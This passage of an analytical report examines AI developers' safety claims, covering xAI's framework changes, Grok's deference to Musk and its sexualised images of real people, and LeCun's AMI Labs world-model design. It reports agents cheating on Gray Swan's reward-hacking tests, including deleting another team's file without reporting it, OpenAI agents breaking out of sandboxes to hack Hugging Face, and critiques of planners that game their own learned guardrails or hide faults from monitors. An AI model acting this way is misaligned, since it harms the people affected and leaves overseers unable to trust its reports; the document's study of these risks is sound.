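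On 30 December 2025, xAI (2025) revised the framework to comply with California's new law on frontier AI. It kept both limits, adopted the law's broader definition of a catastrophe and promised to review risks such as the model evading oversight before using a model widely inside the company. xAI (2026) then reorganised the rules around the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI models, in a version that took effect on 30 June 2026.

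| Version | Restricted biology and chemistry | Lying on MASK | If running a system is too dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 (draft) | Suggested limits on test scores | Suggested limit of 50% | "Would" shut it down |
| August 2025 | Answers under 1 in 20 | Under 1 in 2 | "May" shut it down |
| December 2025 | Answers under 1 in 20 | Under 1 in 2 | "May" shut it down |
| June 2026 | No number | No number | "May" shut it down |

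The June version is stronger in some ways. xAI committed to assessing each frontier model fully at least once a year, evaluating models before public release, and releasing them only if it finds the risks "acceptable". It also added harmful manipulation to its list of dangers. In December, xAI had relied on Grok's ordinary refusals to prevent misuse for hacking, because outside testers rated its models below a human professional. In June, it acknowledged that frontier models could give attackers meaningful help, and it added specific training, filters and monitoring.

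xAI has removed its two quantitative thresholds for acceptable risk, an unusual step for a developer. It now refers to "risk tiers" without stating where they begin, so outsiders can check whether xAI assessed a model but not whether the model should have passed. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) finds that several large developers have published fuller frameworks, though these sometimes lack quantitative thresholds too.

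### How truthful Grok is

Soon after Grok 4's launch, users noticed that it was looking up Musk's opinions. The blogger Simon Willison asked it which side it supported in the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians, and requested a one-word answer. Grok searched X for Musk's posts on the subject and then answered "Israel". Willison found no instruction to do this in the system prompt. He guessed that Grok searched for Musk's views because it could identify xAI as its maker and Musk as xAI's owner.

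xAI gave much the same explanation on 15 July. When someone asked what it thought, Grok reasoned that an AI has no opinions and went looking for the company's. xAI then instructed it to rely on independent analysis, whatever Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok had said. The explanation is believable, but it's awkward for Musk's theory. Musk wanted a model that would follow the evidence wherever it led, and this one deferred to its owner without anyone telling it to.

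Musk has also intervened more directly in Grok's answers. In July 2025 Grok told a user that misinformation was the biggest threat to Western civilisation. Musk called the answer idiotic and promised to fix it, and the next day Grok named low birth rates, one of his longstanding worries. Which threat is "biggest" is partly a matter of values, and no new evidence had emerged between the two answers. The New York Times later asked several versions of Grok 41 political questions written by the research organisation NORC. It found that by 11 July xAI's changes had moved the answers to the right on more than half the questions and to the left on about a third. Neither shift shows that an answer became less accurate.

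That November, Grok complimented Musk in replies to users, saying, among other things, that he was fitter than the basketball player LeBron James. Musk said people had manipulated Grok with adversarial prompts.

Most of these cases concern Grok as it appears on X, and some tests of the underlying model are more favourable. In November 2025 Anthropic tested several companies' models with 1,350 pairs of political requests, such as asking for one essay defending a policy and another attacking it. A model scored well if it helped both sides equally well. Grok 4 scored 96%, against 95% for Anthropic's own Claude Opus 4.1 and 97% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Anthropic competes with xAI, so it had no obvious reason to favour Grok. However, the test measures fairness, so a model could score well while getting the facts wrong.

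The testing company Artificial Analysis measures models' factual knowledge and lets them say that they don't know. *Grok 4.7 Agents Score 46.3% Coding, 19.6% Legal Success* (Cross, 2026) reports that Grok 4.7, released in September 2026, answered 47% of the questions correctly and had a "hallucination rate" of 29%, which is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model fails to get right. Grok 4.7 therefore gave a false answer to about 15% of all the questions (29% of the remaining 53%). It declined to answer most of the other questions it didn't get right.

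When Artificial Analysis introduced the test in November 2025, Grok 4 got about 40% right with a hallucination rate of 64%, so it answered about 39% of all questions wrongly. In the roughly fourteen months between the two models' releases, Grok's accuracy rose a little and it became much better at declining to answer when it would otherwise have been wrong. This is the best evidence that xAI has made its models more truthful, at least on questions with agreed answers.

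xAI has also begun to train against dishonesty more directly. Its *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) explains that during training, another language model judges how bad Grok's behaviour is and reduces its reward accordingly. As with the debuggers Musk proposed, the risk is that Grok learns to hide its lies from the judge, so xAI needs separate tests to check whether this has happened.

### Sexualised images of real people

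In late December 2025, X gave users a button for using Grok to edit pictures on the site. Many users asked Grok to put women in bikinis or transparent clothes, and it publicly posted the results, including some pictures of children.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, examined a random sample of 20,000 of the 4.6 million images Grok produced over 11 days. It estimated that about 3 million of the 4.6 million were sexualised, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. The estimate does not separate altered photographs of real people from invented figures, so it doesn't measure how many people were victims.

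This time xAI could not blame a rogue line in a prompt. Most people had simply asked Grok for the pictures, using a feature that the company had just made easier to find, although Musk said that adversarial hacking sometimes made Grok do unexpected things. Grok's account acknowledged "lapses in safeguards". Musk said that he knew of no naked images of minors made by Grok, and that users who made illegal images would face the same consequences as if they had uploaded them.

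On 9 January, X limited image generation in replies to paying subscribers. Five days later it announced that Grok on X would no longer edit photographs of real people to show them in revealing clothes, and that elsewhere it would block such images in countries where they were illegal. Reuters reporters then uploaded photographs of themselves and colleagues and told Grok that the people shown had not consented. Grok produced sexualised images in 45 of 55 cases, and in 29 of 43 when the reporters tried again later in the month. The rival chatbots they tried refused to produce such images.

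Governments reacted quickly:

- Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok.
- Britain's media regulator, Ofcom, opened an investigation of X on 12 January.
- California's attorney general opened an investigation and ordered xAI to stop producing the images.
- The European Commission opened formal proceedings against X on 26 January, to examine whether it had assessed the risks before adding Grok's features.

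MadRobot's *New Mexico sues Elon Musk himself* (2026) reports that the state sued Musk, xAI, X and SpaceX, alleging that Grok made sexual images of real children in the state and that the companies ignored warnings from staff. No court has ruled on these claims. If documents or testimony support the claim about warnings, it will be hard to describe the images as the result of an unforeseen fault.

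None of this violated xAI's safety framework, which the company had updated on 30 December. The framework's two numerical limits covered weapons and lying, and a safety policy for catastrophes need not cover every harm. But xAI had also written in the framework that putting Grok on X helped safety, because the company could watch Grok's public behaviour and respond rapidly. The images were public from the beginning, and xAI took about two weeks to announce a general block, which did not fully work.

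Musk's founding argument was little help here either. Curiosity gives an AI no reason to refuse to undress someone in a photograph. An AI that cared about truth might object to a fake picture passed off as real, but most of these users were not trying to fool anyone, and the women objected because they had not consented to the pictures.

### Inside SpaceX

Musk registered xAI in Nevada as a benefit corporation, a legal form much like Anthropic's. The company had given up that status by May 2024, while Musk was suing OpenAI and accusing it of putting profit first. CNBC discovered the change more than a year later. In March 2025 xAI merged with X, and in February 2026 SpaceX bought the combined company in a share exchange that valued it at $250 billion.

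Musk's main public reason for the SpaceX deal was to build data centres in space, where they could use constant sunlight. He did not present the deal as a way to make AI safer, but it gave xAI's parent company a reason to be frank about Grok, because American companies that offer shares to the public must disclose their risks. *SpaceX US securities filing reveals xAI details, insight into AI regulatory risks* (Swift, 2026) describes "unvarnished disclosures" about Grok's legal problems in the filing SpaceX made that May. SpaceX could be sued for leaving a serious risk out of the filing, whereas xAI had chosen what to put in its early safety frameworks.

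Six of the eleven people who founded xAI with Musk had left by mid-February 2026, and press reports in March said the last of them had left too. Babuschkin said in August 2025 that he was leaving to invest in AI safety, and Greg Yang stepped back because of illness. Musk described some of the later exits as part of a reorganisation. The group that made the original case for xAI no longer runs it, but the departures are poor evidence of a quarrel over safety.

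CNN reported in January 2026 that three members of xAI's small safety team had left in the weeks before the image scandal, and that Musk had complained internally about restrictions on Grok's image tools. In February an unnamed former employee, who may have had a grievance, told The Verge that "safety is a dead org at xAI". Musk replied that safety was everyone's job at his companies and that they did not need a separate department to reassure outsiders.

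Musk's answer has some merit, because engineers who build a product can often fix its faults faster than a separate team. But someone has to be able to delay a release when the engineers and their chief executive want to go ahead. xAI wrote in its frameworks that it assigns "risk owners" to particular dangers. It has not said publicly who they are or whether they can overrule Musk.

### Agents that cheat

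In September 2026 SpaceX released Grok 4.7, a model for long tasks. Deutscher (2026) reported the release under the headline *SpaceX launches Grok 4.7 with long-horizon processing, safety upgrades*. The security start-up Gray Swan published an independent measurement of the model's behaviour that December.

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* includes a test of reward hacking, which means cheating to complete a task. An agent might tamper with the program that scores its work, or reach its goal by doing something it should know is off limits. In one scenario, a user asked an agent to free up space in shared file storage. The agent deleted a large file that another team was still using and did not report the deletion.

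*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that xAI's Grok 4.7 cheated in an average of 50.9% of runs when Gray Swan tested 20 models as agents. Gray Swan used 25 scenarios in 11 simulated settings and ran each variant five times. Only Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated more often, at 62.8%. The worst of the four open-weight models cheated in 44.1% of runs, and the best model overall, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, cheated in 0.8%.

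With only 25 scenarios, the margins of error are wide. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 4.1%, with a range of 1.2% to 7.8%. Small differences between models mean little, but chance can't plausibly explain the gap between Grok and the leaders. Gray Swan sells private tests to AI developers, which is a possible conflict of interest, but it pays for the public tests itself, keeps control of the results and publishes the data.

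The result is directly relevant to Dwarkesh Patel's objection to Musk that a model could get its physics right and still lie about its own work. Some of the cheating Gray Swan counts involves crossing a boundary without lying about it, so the 50.9% figure covers more than dishonesty. Grok 4.7 also scored better on factual questions, which shows that a model can become more willing to admit ignorance and still cheat often when it has a task to complete.

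InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian version of a TechCrunch article, reports that TechCrunch asked SpaceXAI for comment but includes no reply. In its June framework, xAI had promised to test agents in closed environments and to train against deception. The framework set no rate of cheating that would stop a release, so outsiders can't tell whether the company would accept a rate of 50.9%.

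## AMI Labs, founded by a critic of AI doom

Yann LeCun, who founded Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI) Labs, isn't worried about human extinction "at all", according to *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026). Elon Musk, by contrast, founded an AI company after warning that AI might destroy humanity. LeCun also promises safer AI, but he does so because he thinks the rest of the industry is using the wrong design.

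LeCun had no part in the OpenAI crisis. In the late 1980s he built the convolutional neural network, a design still used in phone cameras and medical scans. He shared the 2018 Turing Award, computer science's highest honour, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. Unlike them, he is not deeply concerned about the risks of AI.

### From Meta to AMI Labs

On 19 November 2025 LeCun announced on Facebook that he would leave Meta at the end of the year, after 12 years there. He said he was starting a company to continue his research programme and bring about "the next big revolution in AI" (Channels TV, 2025). He wanted systems that understand the physical world, reason and plan. NDTV reported that he told colleagues in a memo that Meta would be a partner of the new company and would "have access to its innovations". Unlike some who left OpenAI, he was not accusing his employer of recklessness.

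He brought the name AMI from Meta. In a talk transcribed in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, he explained that he dislikes the term AGI because he considers human intelligence quite specialised, and that he pronounces AMI like the French word for "friend".

Smith (2025) reported that by December LeCun was in talks to raise money at a valuation of about $3.5 billion, although the company had not yet launched. In March 2026 it raised $1.03 billion. AgentWiki's *Yann LeCun AMI Labs* puts the company's value before the investment at $3.5 billion and calls the deal Europe's largest seed round. Those figures imply that the investors bought roughly 23% of the company. Safe Superintelligence had raised about the same amount in its first round.

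LeCun is the executive chairman. According to *AMI Labs*, a page by Serena, one of the company's investors, the chief executive is Alexandre LeBrun, who sold an earlier start-up, Wit.ai, to Facebook, and the chief science officer is Saining Xie. AMI has offices in Paris, New York, Montreal and Singapore.

The company does not expect to sell a product for around five years, according to the Wikipedia article *Advanced Machine Intelligence Labs*. Its first official partner is Nabla, a French company, also led by LeBrun, whose software writes up doctors' conversations with patients. In September 2026 Michael Rabbat, AMI's vice-president of world models, said the company was in a "research and building phase" and would not discuss products, according to ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026), which summarises a TechCrunch report. Safe Superintelligence also planned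 years without a product, but its founders said the delay would protect safety, whereas LeCun's company needs the time for research.

### Why he thinks language models are a dead end

LeCun thinks language models are useful but won't lead to real intelligence, because text leaves out most of what people know about the world. In July 2026, he told an audience in Paris that a child learns more about the world by watching it than the biggest chatbot learns from all the text online (Dina, 2026, *A toddler beats ChatGPT*).

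He has given figures for this in other talks. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and the optic nerves carry perhaps 2 megabytes a second to the brain. That makes about 115 terabytes, roughly as much as all the text used to train a large language model. A child therefore has plenty to learn from before learning to read, but that doesn't mean the child knows as much, because vision is much more repetitive than text, with each moment nearly the same as the one before.

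A better argument is that people learn faster than machines. *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (LeCun, 2022), the position paper behind AMI's research, points out that a teenager can learn to drive in about 20 hours. A self-driving system may need thousands of trials to learn that taking a bend too fast ends badly. The teenager already knows roughly what will happen, and so avoids most fatal mistakes. LeCun attributes this to a world model, a learned model that predicts how a situation will change, including in response to one's own actions. Ilya Sutskever noticed the same gap between people and machines but has not said publicly how he would close it.

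LeCun said in Seoul in October 2026 that language models, by contrast, do not reliably predict the consequences of actions (Nam, 2026, *AI pioneer sees Korea's role in developing world model*). This matters most for machines that act in the physical world, such as robots, because they can't undo their mistakes.

Some of LeCun's criticism of language models is out of date. In a session summarised in Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI*, he objected that they spend the same amount of computation on every response, however hard the question, and can't think for long. Models that reason before they answer can now think for longer and spend more computation on harder questions. *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박* (박, 2026) reports that he also told journalists in Seoul that today's AI mostly reproduces what people already know, "except for mathematics and software development". That exception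 is large, because AI is itself software and designing it takes a good deal of mathematics. Language models could therefore help to invent their own successors even if LeCun is right that they are not the final design.

### Why he does not expect AI to wipe out humanity

In the session that Digital Watch summarises, LeCun thought AI could reach human level within 5 to 10 years, probably through a new design, so his confidence does not depend on powerful AI being far away. He disagrees with the pessimists about what goals such a system would have and how much warning people would get.

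LeCun has argued for years that intelligence does not come with a desire to dominate. In his view, people have that desire because they evolved as social animals competing for status, and engineers have no reason to build it into a machine. People who expect a catastrophe mostly accept this but answer that one could happen without such a desire. They argue that a machine with almost any goal can achieve it better if it stays switched on, keeps control of its situation and acquires resources, which they call instrumental convergence. The computer scientist Stuart Russell puts it as "you can't fetch the coffee when you're dead". This doesn't prove that a machine would act on such reasons, since a good design might prevent it. But it makes the dispute about engineering rather than human nature, so LeCun has to show that his design works.

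In Seoul, LeCun called an AI takeover science fiction and said that current systems aren't clever enough to control humanity. He argued that AI improves gradually and in many separate fields, so a superhuman system can't appear suddenly. Most pessimists are worried about later systems, and LeCun is trying to build one. Gradual progress would help if people used the time to find and correct faults. It would help much less if a system learned to hide its faults before it became dangerous, because each small step would then look safe.

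LeCun also said that, with suitable safety standards, developing AI is safer than building jets. Aviation is a good precedent for careful engineering, but engineers made flying safe partly by investigating crashes, which people who weren't on board survived to learn from. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute expects the first serious failure of a superintelligence to kill everyone, which would leave nobody to investigate. LeCun's comparison is reasonable if AI fails in small ways first. Aviation safety also depends on regulators who can ground a plane, so the comparison supports strict rules more than it supports trusting the manufacturer.

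Forlini asked him about the OpenAI agents that hacked Hugging Face. He had "zero concerns" and called such incidents "totally preventable". He said the agents were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do", but their sandboxes (the closed environments meant to contain them) were "leaky and horribly designed". He may well be right that better sandboxes would have stopped them. But the pessimists fear systems that pursue their goals in ways nobody wanted, and an agent that breaks into another company to complete its assigned task is a small example. Containment also gets harder as agents get better at finding security holes.

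The rest of LeCun's case is about the harm he says the warnings do and the people who give them. He told Axios (*AI godfather Yann LeCun's blunt advice for the AI age*, 2026) that extinction fears are "extremely destructive", and that a small proportion of high school students are depressed because they have read that AI will kill everyone. He told Forlini that many people in AI safety have "an agenda to push", and called Anthropic's Dario Amodei "deluded". If students are suffering, that is a good reason to speak carefully, but it doesn't affect whether the forecasts are correct. LeCun has a commercial interest too, since AMI becomes more valuable if investors decide that language models are a dead end, but he held these views long before he had a company, so they are probably sincere.

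### Predicting what matters instead of every pixel

AMI's technology is a joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), which it uses in place of a generative model. A generative model trained on video learns to produce the next frame, pixel by pixel. If the video comes from a car driving past trees, the model can learn where the road will go, but no model can predict how each leaf will move in the wind. The generative model therefore wastes effort on the leaves or produces a blurry image. AMI Labs argues on its website that generative methods have been "astonishingly successful" for language but work poorly on much of the data that cameras and other sensors collect.

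A JEPA leaves the leaves out. Training works like this:

1. An encoder turns the present scene, *x*, into a list of numbers, *E*(*x*), called an embedding or encoding.
2. The encoder does the same to the scene that really came next, *y*, giving *E*(*y*).
3. A predictor takes *E*(*x*) and the action taken, *a*, and guesses the encoding of the next scene, *P*(*E*(*x*), *a*).
4. Training adjusts the encoder and the predictor to reduce the distance between the guess and *E*(*y*).

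The system never has to draw the next scene, so it can encode a pedestrian's position and omit the leaves to make the prediction easier.

With this design, the encoder can give every scene the same numbers, so that the predictor is always right but the system has learned nothing. Researchers call this collapse. In 2022 LeCun proposed training for encodings that are informative as well as predictable. In November 2025 he and Randall Balestriero published a simpler remedy, LeJEPA, which pushes the encodings to spread out evenly in every direction, like a round cloud of points. They proved, under certain assumptions, that this shape gives the lowest expected error when people later use the encodings for other tasks.

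A world model only makes predictions. To act, a system also needs a way to evaluate them, which LeCun calls the cost module. This module gives each predicted situation a single number, which is higher when the situation is worse. One part of the module, the intrinsic cost, is fixed by the designers. The other part, the critic, learns to estimate future intrinsic cost. An actor module proposes sequences of actions, the world model predicts where each will lead, and the actor searches for the sequence with the lowest total cost. It carries out the first action, observes the result and makes a new plan. Control engineers have used predictive models in a similar way since the 1950s, but LeCun adds a world model learned mostly by observation.

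LeCun calls such a system "objective-driven AI". Costs that describe the job are its task objectives, and costs that penalise harm are its guardrails.

### A robot chooses between two plans

Suppose a warehouse robot has to carry a box to a bench, and a worker is standing in the aisle. The robot can go straight past the worker in 10 seconds (plan A) or around the shelves in 16 (plan B). The task penalty is one point per second, so without a guardrail the robot chooses plan A.

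Now the designers add a guardrail with a penalty of 100 points times the predicted chance of touching a person. The world model predicts a 20% chance for plan A and 1% for plan B.

| Plan | Task cost | Predicted chance of contact | Guardrail cost | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, past the worker | 10 | 20% | 20 | 30 |
| B, round the shelves | 16 | 1% | 1 | 17 |

The robot now chooses plan B because it worked out that plan A was risky and compared the two. Nobody trained it to avoid this worker in this aisle, and it would compare plans the same way in a warehouse it had never seen if its predictions were good there.

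The choice depends on the weight of the guardrail. Plan B takes 6 seconds longer and lowers the chance of contact by 19 percentage points, so the two plans tie when the weight is about 32 (6 divided by 0.19). At a weight of 20, plan A would score 14 points and plan B 16.2. The lower score wins, so the robot would brush past the worker to save time. Designers could avoid this with a fixed limit, such as rejecting any plan with more than a 2% chance of contact. Meta's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* mentions "hard-coded behavioral constraints" among the intrinsic costs. But the limit can't be zero, because no plan near people is entirely free of risk, so the robot would never move.

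### Whether this is safe by design

In slides for a March 2024 lecture at Harvard (LeCun 2024), LeCun listed systems that are controllable and safe "by design, not by fine-tuning" among his aims, well before he had a company to promote. Fine-tuning a language model to refuse dangerous requests makes a bad answer less likely, but a cleverly worded request can sometimes still get one. The kind of planner LeCun wants checks every plan against its guardrails before acting, so users can't get around them by rewording a request.

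This is a real advantage. The rules are also in one place, where engineers can read and test them, while a language model's behavior depends on billions of numbers. LeCun is not entirely consistent about fine-tuning, since he told the reporters in Seoul that it can stop language models from giving dangerous answers. He could reply that fine-tuning is good enough for a chatbot but not for a robot.

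His claim is easiest to believe in the industries AMI has chosen. The company lists industrial process control first, then automation, wearable devices, robotics and healthcare. In a chemical plant, for example, designers can measure temperature and pressure and know which values are dangerous, and the system can only turn certain valves. The claim is much harder to defend for a system with human-level intelligence that can do almost anything.

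#### Someone has to write the costs

Steven Byrnes, a researcher who works full time on this problem, examined the 2022 paper in *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (Byrnes, 2023). He thinks the design could lead to a controllable or kind AI if somebody worked out what to put in the intrinsic cost, but that nobody has.

LeCun's examples include hunger, pain and curiosity. Byrnes argues that each would give a capable AI a reason to resist people. An AI that dislikes a low battery would prefer not to depend on humans to recharge it. A curious AI would want to explore without asking permission. Removing these three wouldn't be enough, because an AI that only wanted to design a better solar cell would also do better with more power and fewer interruptions.

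LeCun does include kinder drives, such as finding people's company and praise rewarding and their pain unpleasant. But he describes them in only a few phrases, so Byrnes had to guess how they might work. In Byrnes's version, people watch videos from the robot's camera and score each moment for whether someone nearby is happy, in pain or praising the robot. Developers train a network on the scores, freeze it and put it in the cost module. The AI could then get an excellent score by strapping people to beds and giving them heroin, since they would be in no pain and might keep thanking it.

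The warehouse robot has a small version of this problem. Its guardrail covers only touching people, so it could still park the box in front of a fire exit. The designers can add a guardrail against that once they think of it, and they might eventually think of nearly everything a robot in one building could do wrong. But the harmful actions available to an AI that invents new technology would include some that nobody has imagined.

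LeCun also wants the intrinsic cost to be immutable, so that the AI can't gradually learn bad behaviour. That is sensible if the cost is right, but it also makes any mistakes in the cost permanent. The protection is also incomplete, because in the 2022 design another module, the configurator, prepares the system for each task and may "modulate" the intrinsic cost. If it can turn down a guardrail for one task, the safety of the whole system depends partly on the configurator adjusting the cost correctly.

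#### Learned costs can be gamed

Engineers can write a formula for speed or pressure, but not for "a person is in pain". For that they need a trained network, which will make mistakes. These mistakes are a serious problem because the planner searches for the plan with the lowest cost, and a dangerous plan scores very low if the network wrongly rates it as harmless.

Suppose the robot considers 1,000 fast routes, all of them dangerous, and the guardrail network recognises the danger 99% of the time. It will wrongly pass about ten, perhaps including one where a shelf hides the worker from the camera. These ten look both fast and safe, so the robot will prefer them to the slower, safe detour round the shelves. The robot therefore takes a dangerous route nearly every time, even though the guardrail is right in 99% of cases.

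Byrnes calls the AI its own adversary in this situation. He imagines an AI that likes watching happy people and discovers that a film with strange textures scores better than real happy people. Freezing the network doesn't help, because its mistakes remain and the search has more time to find them. The critic has a similar weakness because it learned from past situations, and the more original a plan is, the less it resembles them.

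Designers can make this harder by using several networks that were trained differently, or by limiting the planner to familiar kinds of action. Both would help a warehouse robot considerably, but limiting actions is less attractive for a system built to produce new ideas.

#### The world model can be wrong

The guardrail is applied to the world model's predictions, so it can only be as good as they are. With a weight of 100, the robot goes past the worker (plan A) whenever the predicted chance of contact is below 7%. If the true chance is 20% but the model predicts 5%, plan A's total penalty is 15 points and plan B's is still 17, so the robot takes plan A even though its guardrail is working perfectly.

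The JEPA method adds a risk of its own because it saves effort by dropping details that are hard to predict, and some of those details can matter, like the hand of a child reaching round a corner. If the encoder drops the hand, no guardrail can react to it. Engineers would also find it harder to see what went wrong, because the plan consists of encodings, not words or pictures. They can train a separate decoder to turn the encodings back into images, but the decoder may make mistakes too.

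### How well the world models work

Before they left Meta, LeCun and Rabbat worked on V-JEPA 2, a model Meta released in June 2025. The researchers trained it on more than a million hours of internet video, then on less than 62 hours of video from robot arms. To direct a robot arm, they gave the model a picture of the result they wanted. The model predicted the outcomes of many possible movements and chose the movement whose predicted outcome had the encoding closest to the picture's. In laboratories that had supplied none of the training data, robot arms controlled by the model picked up unfamiliar objects and put them in the right place in 65% to 80% of attempts. The model took 16 seconds to plan each action, compared with about four minutes for a model that generates video.

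These results are good evidence that the method can plan after very little training with robots. They are not evidence of safety, since the system minimized only the distance from the goal and the robot had no guardrails. The system also needed pictures of intermediate steps for the longer tasks and was sensitive to the camera's position. The researchers sensibly limited how far the arm could move at once, because the model's training included few large movements.

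Results on tests of basic physics are also mixed. In early 2025, Meta researchers tested an earlier version on pairs of videos, one of which showed something impossible, such as an object vanishing behind a screen. On one set of tests, its predictions were further off for the impossible video 98% of the time, so its errors could be used to identify that video. On a harder set that Meta released later, most models did little better than chance, while people were almost always right.

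More recent work has not settled the matter. *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (Tech Times, 2026) reports that preprints from LeCun's circle in late May 2026 supported the theory behind JEPA but found that current models are still brittle. *Yann LeCun tient peut-être la preuve* (Cadot, 2026) describes a study LeCun and Balestriero published in October, in which a small model trained on suitable data formed a better picture of the world than a language model 660 times its size. This supports LeCun's view that size isn't everything. But a planner needs a world model that is accurate in the unusual situations its search leads it into, and a model can be much better than a language model without being accurate enough for planning.

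AMI could provide more direct evidence by publishing how often its guardrails fail when the planner has thousands of options, and how that rate changes in unfamiliar surroundings. Such a test would fit its promise of open publications and open source.

### Safer technology without a feared catastrophe

LeCun shows that a founder can claim to have a safer technology without thinking that a catastrophe is likely. But making that claim isn't enough to make AMI's founding safety-justified. LeCun has explained how his design would make AI safer, in more detail than Safe Superintelligence has given for its own approach, but he started AMI because he thinks language models can't reach human-level intelligence. Safety is the last of the four aims on the company's website, and he would presumably have founded AMI even if language models were perfectly safe.

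LeCun's optimism spares him some difficulties that other founders face, such as having to claim that their rivals will destroy the world or that they must reach superintelligence first. It also gives him less reason to be cautious. Byrnes compares LeCun's 2022 position paper to a plan for breeding a new intelligent species that spends a few sentences on whether the species will care about people. He thinks researchers should halt such a project until they have solved that problem. LeCun treats it as ordinary engineering to be done along the way, which is harder to accept from a company with a billion dollars than in a position paper.

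For people who fear superintelligence, the most worrying possibility is that LeCun is right that language models won't lead to human-level AI, and AMI finds a method that does, but his guardrails can't reliably control it. Open publication would spread the method quickly. Anyone with the code could then remove the guardrails and write different objectives, because an objective-driven system pursues whatever its cost module specifies.

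## Founders who left large labs for other reasons

LeCun is one of many researchers who have recently left a large AI developer for reasons that have little to do with safety. Investors and journalists call the companies they start neolabs. Radical Ventures, an investment firm that backs such companies, defines a neolab as a start-up that pursues long-term technical breakthroughs, usually founded by scientists and engineers from leading AI companies or universities. Safe Superintelligence (SSI), Thinking Machines and AMI Labs all fit this definition. The other neolabs are a useful comparison group. If founders who left to do better science make the same promises about safety as founders who left over safety, readers can learn little about either group from those promises.

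After ChatGPT's release, the frontier seemed closed to newcomers. Radical Ventures recalls that training looked too expensive for start-ups, a few companies employed most of the best researchers, and the big cloud providers had each picked a partner. Then SSI raised $1 billion with ten employees and no product, which suggested that investors would fund a team and an idea. Radical makes money from this kind of investment, so it has reason to make these start-ups sound important, but the sums are large regardless.

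| Company | Where the founders had worked | Round announced | Money raised | Main reason given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Periodic Labs | OpenAI, Google DeepMind | September 2025 | $300 million | Science |
| Reflection AI | Google DeepMind | October 2025 | $2 billion, at a valuation of $8 billion | Open models, national competition |
| Humans& | Anthropic, xAI, Google, Stanford | January 2026 | At least $480 million, at about $4.5 billion | Human collaboration |
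| Ineffable Intelligence | Google DeepMind | April 2026 | $1.1 billion, at $5.1 billion | New research method |
| Recursive Superintelligence | Several large labs, Salesforce, Uber | May 2026 | $650 million, at $4.65 billion | New research method (self-improvement) |
| Mirendil | Anthropic, xAI | June 2026 | $200 million, at $1 billion | Self-improving AI for everyone |
| Noeri | Stanford | November 2026 | $110 million | Self-improving AI |
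| Discovery Loop | Google | December 2026 | $1.2 billion | Science |

These rounds total about $6 billion, less than 1% of what Anthropic alone had committed to computing power by October 2026. Nvidia invested in at least five of the eight. Alphabet, through Google or its venture arm GV, invested in at least three, including two with founders who left Google DeepMind.

### Open models "the West can own"

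Misha Laskin led reward modelling (training the system that scores a model's answers) for Google's Gemini models. Ioannis Antonoglou was a founding engineer at DeepMind and worked on AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. They launched Reflection AI in March 2025 to build "superintelligent agents capable of doing knowledge work", starting with programming, according to *Partnering with Reflection* by Sequoia Capital, one of the company's investors.

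Seven months later their pitch had changed. eWeek's *Ex-DeepMind Staff Raise $2B to Challenge China's AI Edge* quotes the company as wanting to build open models "so capable that they become the obvious choice" worldwide, to keep the foundation of intelligence "open and accessible". Kosner's *The Race to Unlock Superintelligence*, written for Sequoia, describes the goal as "open frontier models the West can own".

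The case for openness is mainly about power, but it can also be about safety. A company that alone controlled a superintelligence could use it to dominate everyone else, and no company can withdraw a model that everybody already has. But publishing weights spreads access much more evenly than power, because people still need chips to run the model. If an open model needs 16 chips per copy, a university with 160 chips can run ten copies, while a company with a million chips can run 62,500, or use some of them to train the next model.

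The patriotic version of the pitch fits badly with openness, since people in China can download an American open model as easily as Americans can. The West would own the skill to make such models and the influence that comes from having other people build on them. National competition is also a reason to hurry. Neither version of the pitch addresses the risk of an AI escaping human control, and such an AI would be no safer if everyone had a copy. Reflection has named a real danger and a partial remedy, which is more than most of these companies have done, but a founder who worried mainly about accidents would not have chosen this plan.

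### Science and human collaboration

Liam Fedus, a vice-president of research at OpenAI who helped create ChatGPT, left in March 2025 to start Periodic Labs with Ekin Dogus Cubuk, who had led work at Google DeepMind on discovering new materials. The American Bazaar (2025) quotes Fedus as saying that AI's main objective "is not to automate white-collar work" but "to accelerate science". The company's first target is a superconductor, a material that carries electricity without resistance. According to Contrary Research, its first laboratory makes materials by powder synthesis, a cheap method that works for a large share of solid materials. Periodic plans to train a model on that problem, broaden it, and sell it to manufacturers whose researchers now run their experiments by hand.

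Laboratory results are harder to fake than good marks from a human rater, because a material either superconducts or it doesn't. Training on them makes for better science and removes one way a model can learn to please people instead of being right. But Fedus's reason for founding Periodic doesn't depend on other labs being careless. Periodic also seems to want a very good scientific model rather than the strongest general one, so it is doubtful whether it counts as a frontier lab.

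The same doubt applies to Discovery Loop, which Jeff Dean, formerly Google's chief scientist and an early investor in Periodic, founded with other senior Google staff. The Financial Times, summarised in AIAIAI.FYI's *Startups*, reported in early December 2026 that Discovery Loop had hired 43 people, with Radical Ventures leading its first funding round. The company is a public benefit corporation, like Anthropic and Thinking Machines, but that doesn't make it a safety company. Founders can choose the public benefit, and Discovery Loop aims to speed up scientific progress, which is a different benefit from safe AI.

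Humans& brings together Georges Harik, an early Google employee; Andi Peng, who helped train Claude at Anthropic; Eric Zelikman and Yuchen He, who worked on Grok at xAI; and Noah Goodman, a Stanford psychologist and computer scientist. They want to train models that are better at working with people, and they think AI should strengthen human teams, not replace them. Goodwin (2026), the law firm that advised on the deal, puts the first round above $500 million, slightly more than the $480 million in press reports. Investors valued the company at more than $200 million for each of its roughly 20 employees.

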